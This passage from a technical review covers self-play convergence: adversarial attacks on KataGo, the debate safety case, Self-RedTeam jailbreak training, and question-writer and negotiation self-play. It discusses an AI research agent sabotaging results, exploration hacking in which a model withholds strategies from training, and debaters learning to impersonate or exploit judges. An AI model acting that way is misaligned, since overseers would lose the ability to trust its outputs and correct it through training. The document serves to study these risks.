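The first remedy is to train a function instead of a single response. A network takes everyone's current strategies as input and outputs a response for each player. Suppose its response for Odd is −wx, where w is a positive weight. This response changes sign whenever x does, so the network doesn't have to relearn it. Even's part of the measured distance becomes wx², a parabola with its minimum at x = 0, the fair coin. The solver lets the gradient pass through the response function, so its steps account for how the response will change.

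When the strategies are neural networks, the response function has to take their weights as input. That is manageable for the small networks in Martin and Sandholm's experiments, but a policy with a billion weights would need a response function with a billion inputs.

Their second remedy keeps several candidate responses for each player and measures the gain with the one that currently earns the most. For Odd in matching pennies, two candidates are enough. "Always heads" earns −x and "always tails" earns x, so the better of the two earns exactly |x|. But if training improves only the current best candidate, the others may never become useful, and the method then circles as described above. Martin and Sandholm therefore train all the candidates, with more weight on the better ones. With ten candidates, the best gets ten times the weight of the worst.

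They ran 64 trials per experiment and compared both remedies with methods including extragradient, optimistic steps and the one-step function of Raghunathan and colleagues. Their methods converged fastest in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and a simplified poker called Kuhn poker. In Shapley's game and a three-player version of matching pennies, theirs converged and all the others diverged. These results are encouraging for general-sum games and games with more than two players, where self-play has few guarantees, but the games tested are small. Three-player Kuhn poker, one of the largest of the card and matrix games, has 96 adjustable numbers. For GANs, they measured how closely the generated samples matched the data, not how much either network could gain by switching.

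In *DiffFP*, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) apply trained responses to racing and other games with continuous movement. In each round of fictitious play, they train a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, against the opponent's average strategy so far. They report success rates 30 times as high on average as those of standard reinforcement-learning methods. The convergence theory they build on requires the response error to shrink to zero over the rounds, which a fixed training budget does not ensure. They also note that population-based methods with a finite budget accumulate under-trained policies.

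### How exploitable a strong Go program is

A trained opponent can show that a policy is far from an equilibrium, though it cannot certify that a policy is at one. The best-known case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned through self-play and is much stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo.

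Their method is an approximate best-response search. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary from random weights by having it play against KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new adversary loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little, so they started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

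The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules favoured the adversary, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

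These win rates can be converted into regret. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two copies of KataGo average 0 against each other, while an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo averages 0.94. A player who switched from KataGo to the adversary would gain 0.94, so the regret is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Games between copies of KataGo cannot reveal this, because they average 0 however exploitable the program is.

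Amateurs beat the adversary, KataGo beats amateurs, and the adversary beats KataGo, which forms a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such loops become rarer as play in games like Go gets stronger. The ring attack also worked to some extent against other strong Go programs without further training of the adversary, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

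### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. The table gives the results and the adversary's training computation as a share of the defender's. "Positions" are those the defender examines while choosing a move.

| Defender | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
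|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on hand-written ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (new, non-ring attack) | 6% |
| Same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

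KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence by starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions that exhibit the ring attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary found new ring attacks that worked, and another adversary found a different way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

The second defence is the closest to what an AI developer might do with an automated attacker. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved defender. Defenders soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary they had just trained on. The final defender still lost 42% of games to the last adversary, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. It was also weaker than the original KataGo at ordinary Go, losing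 66% of their games at 4,096 positions per move.

Some of these rounds show how an incomplete search for a strong adversary can make a defender look more robust than it is. The defenders in rounds five, six and eight looked unusually robust because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games. But the final adversary beat all three, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these defenders were no more robust than the last defender.

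The defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find attacks with less computation.

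For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer also lost to a ring attack. Its adversary used more computation than the defender, so this result doesn't show that the attack needs little computation. But the original adversary, which was weaker than an amateur and had never played a transformer, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer when the transformer examined 512 positions per move. In later work that Tseng and colleagues cite, a hybrid of the two designs was more robust but still vulnerable.

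### Why mixed motives are not to blame

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so general-sum payoffs cannot explain these failures. As in every such game, the best-response distance is convex in the players' mixed strategies, and the guarantee for the average strategies of no-regret learners applies. The failures must come from other differences between the theorem and practice: self-play does not descend the distance, training adjusts a network's weights rather than probabilities, and it never includes a thorough search for the best response to the current policy.

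Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional design as the cause and suspect self-play instead. An agent that plays only opponents that match its strength and evaluate positions as it does may rarely explore positions that they all misjudge. KataGo would lose by building a vulnerable ring only if its opponent could attack one, and a copy of KataGo can't. Amateurs easily defend against the attack by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured.

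A developer therefore cannot make self-play safe from exploitation just by designing a game with exactly opposed rewards. Such rewards restore convexity, but KataGo was exploitable even with convexity. General-sum games have the same difficulties and also lack the guarantees that hold for zero-sum games.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that more elaborate training methods might find and remove such weaknesses automatically. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of earlier policies. Another, used to train DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego, approximates an equilibrium using regularisation that changes during training. Comparing such methods fairly requires games in which researchers can compute the distance exactly.

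### Exact measurements in smaller games

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, built such a test with five zero-sum games. One is a version of liar's dice. The other four are variants of noughts and crosses and of the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart), compared with 936 in Leduc poker, which many earlier papers relied on. A compact representation of each game lets the program calculate exact best responses in about 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

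They compared seven training methods across 7,000 runs. Three were policy-gradient methods in self-play, including PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The others were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, R-NaD (the method behind DeepNash) and ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random starts each, then reran the best five settings with ten new starts. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

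None of the four more elaborate methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD came close in some games, but ESCHER was not competitive in any. PSRO did poorly in most games, even though it trains best responses most directly. In one Hex variant, its exploitability (half the best-response distance, with 1 the worst possible value) was at least 0.75 in about 90% of the settings. Training each response for about 20 times as many games made the results worse, perhaps because fewer responses then fit into the fixed number of steps.

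This is good evidence for simple self-play, but not for the plain independent gradient ascent that spirals in matching pennies. The successful methods limit the size of each update and add a bonus for randomising, which has the same stabilising effect as the pull towards the fair coin. Bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results. Widely used software libraries set the bonus to 0.01 or less by default, which may explain why earlier researchers found PPO performed badly in these games.

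Rudolph and colleagues checked one policy-gradient method and found that its policies were still some way from equilibrium, with an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in a variant of noughts and crosses and 0.20 in a variant of Hex. An exploitability of 0.20 means that a perfect opponent would win about 60% of games. A table-based solver reached about 0.001 or less in the same two games.

Rudolph and colleagues caution against generalising too far, because four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each rival method, and all the methods seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps. They had also expected policy gradients to do well, so they published the results of every run. The findings do not support the idea that a more elaborate method is automatically less exploitable, but they also do not show that PSRO or DeepNash would fail to protect a Go program.

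Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that some policy produced during training is close to that equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one. To find that policy, a developer has to measure the distance for many saved policies. In small games the developer can calculate it exactly, as Lockhart and colleagues did when they ran exploitability descent with exact best responses. In Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, the developer would have to train an adversary against each saved policy, and a policy might look best only because its adversary got stuck in training.

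## Self-play between language models and the safety arguments built on it

Two safety arguments for language models depend on self-play reaching an equilibrium. In one, AI systems debate each other before a judge, and in the other, an attacker plays against a defender. Good behaviour is supposed to follow from the equilibrium in both cases, but nobody has proved that training reaches it.

### Debate and its first premise

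Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides which one is right, and training rewards the winner. Supporters hope that honesty will be the winning strategy, because each debater can win by exposing the other's false claims.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on this idea at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is an agent that does AI research for a company inside an offline data centre, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

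1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment stops the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last claim rests partly on arithmetic. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before the developer resets it, and 0.1% of them are errors, it makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as possible, so the claim holds only if effective sabotage takes many more than ten bad actions.

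At a global equilibrium, both debaters' regrets are zero. Training can only get close to this, and how close it must get depends on the rewards. Suppose a debater's reward is 1 lower for a wrong answer than for a correct one. A regret of 0.01 then limits its error rate to 1%. If the difference is only 0.1, the same regret allows an error rate of up to 10%.

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about equilibrium into three parts and propose evidence for each. A mathematical proof would show that models with realistic computing power can play at an equilibrium. Diminishing returns from further training, together with outputs that look reasonable, would show that training has settled at a local equilibrium. The developer would then have to show that this local equilibrium is also approximately a global one.

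The evidence for that last part is thin. Buhl and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for Stackelberg games (where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds) when the strategies fit in a table. They call this weak evidence because debate does not fit in a table. Two-player zero-sum games are also easy to solve in table form, but self-play left KataGo highly exploitable.

They suspect that the main risk is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. They describe their focus on this risk as "mostly a hunch". Gradient descent might also get stuck in a local minimum, and they have no good evidence against that. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, points out that proofs of efficient convergence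 exist for convex loss landscapes, but that the loss landscapes of today's models are usually not convex. Theorem 2 has the same limitation.

One proposed test freezes Alice, the debater who builds the argument, and keeps training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding anything back. Like the search for an adversary against KataGo, this test gives only a lower bound on what an opponent could gain. It also has a weakness that the Go experiments lacked. The same agent plays both roles in training, so a model that holds back good arguments as Alice might also hold them back as Bob.

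Other suggestions include training a model to predict the returns to further exploration, and using many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the agent should have found. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain robust guarantees from any of these. They call this "a major gap" and conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. In its research agenda, UK AISI expects such guarantees to be one piece of a safety case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and internals. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also lists the choice of equilibrium concept as an open problem. AI agents may be able to show each other their code and so commit to actions more credibly than people can, and the usual equilibrium concepts may not capture this.

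### What debate training has shown

Researchers have begun to train models this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The paper reports that a solver trained without an opponent learned to impersonate the judge, write in an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. With an opponent, accuracy on held-out problems stayed at its peak as training continued. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players stable, and accuracy took longer to reach its peak.

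The win rate between the two debaters can stay steady while both are still changing, so the experimenters also matched each saved version against opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later.

Matching pennies illustrates such a comparison. Suppose the players circle the fair coins at a distance of 0.5. Even's payoff then averages 0 against the current Odd, about 0.07 against Odd from a tenth of a lap earlier, and about −0.07 against Odd from a tenth of a lap later. These payoffs show that the players are still moving, but not whether they are circling or steadily improving. Comparing versions further apart can distinguish the two. Against Odd from three quarters of a lap earlier, Even loses about 0.12 on average, which would not happen if newer players were simply better.

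Even at equilibrium, the outcome of a debate depends on the quality of its judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weak judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. This exploitation casts doubt on the claim that equilibrium play is accurate, whether or not training converges.

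### What Self-RedTeam's theorem covers

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a more specific theorem for Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between attacking and defending. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* treats this as an idealised zero-sum game between the two roles. A reward model gives the defender −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a bare refusal. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model.

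To prove this, suppose some prompt led to an unsafe response at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and leave the defender with −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must be at most −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players were not at an equilibrium.

This argument assumes the defender always responds to a given prompt in the same way, but language models usually sample their responses at random, and then the conclusion can fail. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best response is a refusal, worth 0. The defender would answer a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, with a perfect response half the time (+1) and an unsafe one half the time (−1). The attacker gains nothing by switching, because the second prompt also averages 0. Changing the response to a prompt it never receives would not improve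 the defender's score either. The players are therefore at a Nash equilibrium, although the defender would respond unsafely to the second prompt half the time.

If every safe response earns exactly 0, the best-response distance equals the defender's highest failure rate on any prompt, so a distance of 0.01 means that no prompt makes the defender fail more than 1% of the time. But such a reward gives the defender no incentive to be helpful.

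Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They suggest that training moves toward one, because the defender's rate of harmless responses against its training attacker levels off near 100%. But KataGo's retrained defenders also looked secure against the adversary they had just trained on, until new adversaries beat them.

The benchmark results confirm that the models stopped well short of the theorem's equilibrium, where they would give no harmful responses. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful responses to 74% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test set before training and 37% after.

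The more likely reason is the obstacles that also affected KataGo, since the payoffs probably leave the distance convex in the players' mixed strategies. The training rewards include two terms outside the zero-sum game. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites. The intent bonus depends only on the attacker's choice, so it keeps the distance convex by the test for two-player games. The format bonus does too if both roles always follow the format.

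### What Self-RedTeam achieved anyway

Training against a defender that kept adapting made the attacks more varied, because the attacker had to keep searching instead of being rewarded for repeating whatever worked. Measured by similarity of meaning, its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's.

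The defenders also improved. For four models that had already had safety training, scores on harmful-request benchmarks improved by 33% to 45% on average, relative to their starting scores. Qwen2.5-14B failed on 51% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests after training on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37% after self-play.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models against attack methods not used in training, with different judges. One method, PAIR, repeatedly refines a single prompt, and its success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 22% to 11%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%. The theorem's game has only a single exchange, so it does not cover multi-turn attacks. The training also lowered one model's score on a test of instruction-following, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 24.7% to 21.4%.

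### A question-writer with a moving target

In another common form of self-play, one model writes problems and another solves them. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) argues that this arrangement is unstable, focusing on systems such as R-Zero, which reward the first model for problems that the second solves about half the time.

If the solver succeeds with probability v, its average payoff is v, and the writer's is minus the gap between v and one half. When v is above one half, any increase in v lowers the writer's payoff by the same amount. When v is below one half, both gain from easier questions, so the game is general-sum.

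Fan and colleagues' theorem concerns a toy model in which a question's difficulty and the solver's ability are single numbers. The writer aims to set questions that the solver gets right 50% of the time. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the writer sets questions of difficulty 0.5, which the solver gets right 38% of the time. The writer's gradient points towards easier questions, so the writer lowers the difficulty to 0.4. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 1. The solver now gets 65% of the new questions right and would have got 62% of the old ones right, so the writer's step has taken it further from its target.

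This reversal differs from the circling seen in matching pennies because the solver in the toy model improves by the same amount whatever the writer does, so there is no feedback loop to produce a cycle. If the solver stopped improving, a writer with small enough steps would settle close to the 50% mark. The theorem covers only a single update in which the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities. It shows that the writer can lag behind the solver, but it does not show that training fails to converge.

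The experimental evidence is messier. Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero and tested successive question-writers against successive solvers. Accuracy moved up and down, whereas in a stable process later writers would set harder questions and later solvers would do better. The fourth writer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Solvers averaged 44% accuracy on their matching writers' questions, with no trend towards 50%.

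A few rounds of self-play are not enough to distinguish a cycle from noise. The solver also learned from answers chosen by majority vote among its own attempts, and the majority answer is sometimes wrong. Either moving targets or incorrect rewards could explain the pattern, whether or not the best-response distance is convex.

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to train the two models one after the other instead of against each other. They first train the writer to use source documents to produce questions at specified difficulty levels for a fixed solver. They then freeze the writer and train a solver on its questions, from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can see the source document supplies the answers. Across three models and nine benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 10.9 points over the untrained models. The method changes both the timing of the training and the quality of the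 answers, so the total gain does not show how much removing the moving target helped.

### Converging on wrong answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of rewards and training data. A proposer wrote short Python programs with inputs, and a solver predicted what each program would print. A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles.

They compared two rewards for the solver. One depended on whether each prediction matched the program's real output. The other depended on how much the solver's 16 answers agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. The proposer earned more when the solver failed to match either the real output or, in other runs, the output the proposer had claimed. In some runs, a filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs. The table shows the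 solver's final accuracy, which was about 14% before training.

| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Claimed output | Real output | not run | 0.6% |

Every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed, regardless of which rewards the players received. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward.

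Training that collapses under the agreement reward has still converged. Suppose all 16 answers agree on the same wrong output. The solver earns the maximum of 1 for perfect agreement. A proposer judged by the real output also earns the maximum of 1, because the solver is never right. Neither can earn more, so both regrets are zero and this is a Nash equilibrium of the general-sum game. A proof that self-play always reaches equilibrium would not prevent this failure, because the reward is wrong.

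When both rewards depend on the real output, the solver's gain is the proposer's loss, so the game is essentially zero-sum. Without the filter, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output could vary between runs, for example with a randomised ordering. No solver can reliably predict such outputs, so the proposer was rewarded without teaching the solver anything. The filter prevents this by excluding these programs.

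Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every valid program has exactly one output. Runs with the real-output reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 53% even without the filter, while runs with the agreement reward fell to 38% and 18%. So once ambiguous programs were impossible, the reward did determine which runs collapsed. In general, the tasks must have definite answers, whether a filter or the environment ensures it.

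A filter that lets invalid programs through can do damage that is hard to detect. With the agreement reward, letting through 5% of the invalid programs nearly tripled the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training, but test accuracy barely changed. Letting through 40% cut accuracy on the trained task to 0.4%. A developer who watched only a broader test that mixed in other tasks would have missed this collapse, because accuracy on that test was 33%, slightly above its starting level.

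Late in the filtered runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training data. The solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored programs, and loosening the filter did not help.

### When every game ends the same way

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a different failure in a negotiation game. Two players, each with private valuations, trade five kinds of resource, and the player whose holdings end up worth more wins. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

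Real negotiations are usually general-sum because a trade can benefit both sides. This scoring makes the game zero-sum, since such a trade helps only one player win. The one exception is a penalty of 1.5 for breaking the required output format.

As Qwen3-4B-Base trained against itself, its reward rose and its games grew longer, but its win rate against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0, fell. Wins and losses cancel when averaged over the two players, so the average reward can rise only if the model breaks the format less often. A rising reward in zero-sum self-play is therefore not evidence of better strategy.

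Wang, Luo and colleagues trace the failure to a loss of variety. The training method compares each game's reward with the recent average and reinforces whatever did better. Once nearly every game ends the same way, the rewards match the average and the gradient vanishes, whether or not the players have found good strategies.

This is a poor stable point caused by a lack of exploration, not a cycle. The cause is softmax and sampling rather than non-convexity, because the game is zero-sum with two players. A network that is almost certain of its choices has a tiny gradient, as in matching pennies when Even's score difference was 10. If a better line of play comes up once in 10,000 games, a training batch of 128 games has about a 1.3% chance of including it.

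DEPT, the proposed remedy, monitors how varied the outcomes are and whether the average reward has stopped moving. When both suggest that training is stuck, it weakens the reward for the most common outcome and strengthens the reward for rare ones. In negotiation, the model trained with DEPT had an average win rate of 32% against three commercial models, compared with 21% for the best of four rival methods, even though each rival was tested using its best saved version. Because DEPT deliberately prevents play from settling, it would also push players away from a genuine equilibrium at which every game ends the same way, such as the draw that perfect play produces in noughts and crosses.

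### Runs that kept improving

Other recent experiments produced sustained gains by addressing some of the same problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. A Conjecturer role invents practice problems, and a Solver role tries to prove them.

Bailey and colleagues argue that earlier systems of this kind plateau because the Conjecturer learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated problems that teach the Solver nothing. They added a third role, the Guide, which scores each problem on whether it is natural and relates to a theorem the Solver has not yet proved. This score gives the Conjecturer and Solver a common goal, so their relationship is more cooperative than adversarial.

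In fewer than 80 rounds, the system surpassed the performance at which the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method in the comparison would have levelled off. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each problem.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to long tasks in simulated environments. Its system explores an environment, invents tasks there, and splits each task into subtasks that a program can check. If every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for all of them and provides no gradient, as in the negotiation game. Rewards for subtasks still distinguish an attempt that completed three subtasks from one that completed none.

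On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained by self-play succeeded 59.7% of the time without any human-written training tasks. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%. Models trained on human-written tasks did better on all three benchmarks if they had first trained by self-play.

### Whether useful training needs an equilibrium

There is a good argument that equilibrium does not matter for work like this. A developer who wants theorems proved keeps the Solver and discards the Conjecturer, so whether the Conjecturer could have earned more makes no difference. Lean accepts or rejects each proof regardless of how the Solver learned to write it. Regret measures how well a player does within the training game, whereas the developer cares about performance outside it. Pu and colleagues' experiment shows that two players with zero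 regret can be wrong almost every time.

An equilibrium can be the wrong target even when the reward accurately reflects what people want. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, examine a zero-sum game in which models compete to write the response that more users prefer. Suppose 51% of users prefer response A and 49% prefer B. At equilibrium the model always gives A, so a user who asks for ten alternatives gets ten copies of A. A model that gave each response half the time would lose slightly to A in single comparisons, but ten samples from it would almost always include both.

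Cai and Zheng propose a different game, with more players, whose symmetric equilibria preserve this variety. If the model offers k responses at such an equilibrium, at least k/(k + 1) of users on average will like one of them as much as any single rival response. With four responses, that is 80%. They also prove that self-play converges in idealised versions of these games. The outcome for users therefore depends on the choice of game as much as on whether training can solve it.

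Debate can also help without equilibrium play. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic makes a judge's reward labels more accurate on coding and logic problems. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made no difference. A developer could get this benefit by choosing a good critic, without showing that either side had found its best strategy.

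These arguments are strongest where something outside the game can check the result, such as a proof checker, a program's real output or a completed task. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to problems with checkable answers. The debate safety case is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, so a developer cannot just measure the agent's error rate and ignore the equilibrium.

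Even if a judge recognises every unsafe response, testing on random prompts cannot rule out a successful attack. If a defender responds safely to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below about 0.3%, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random and needs only one that works. Self-RedTeam's lower failure rates are useful even without an equilibrium, but a claim that the defender is safe against every prompt requires either an equilibrium or some other argument about the worst case.
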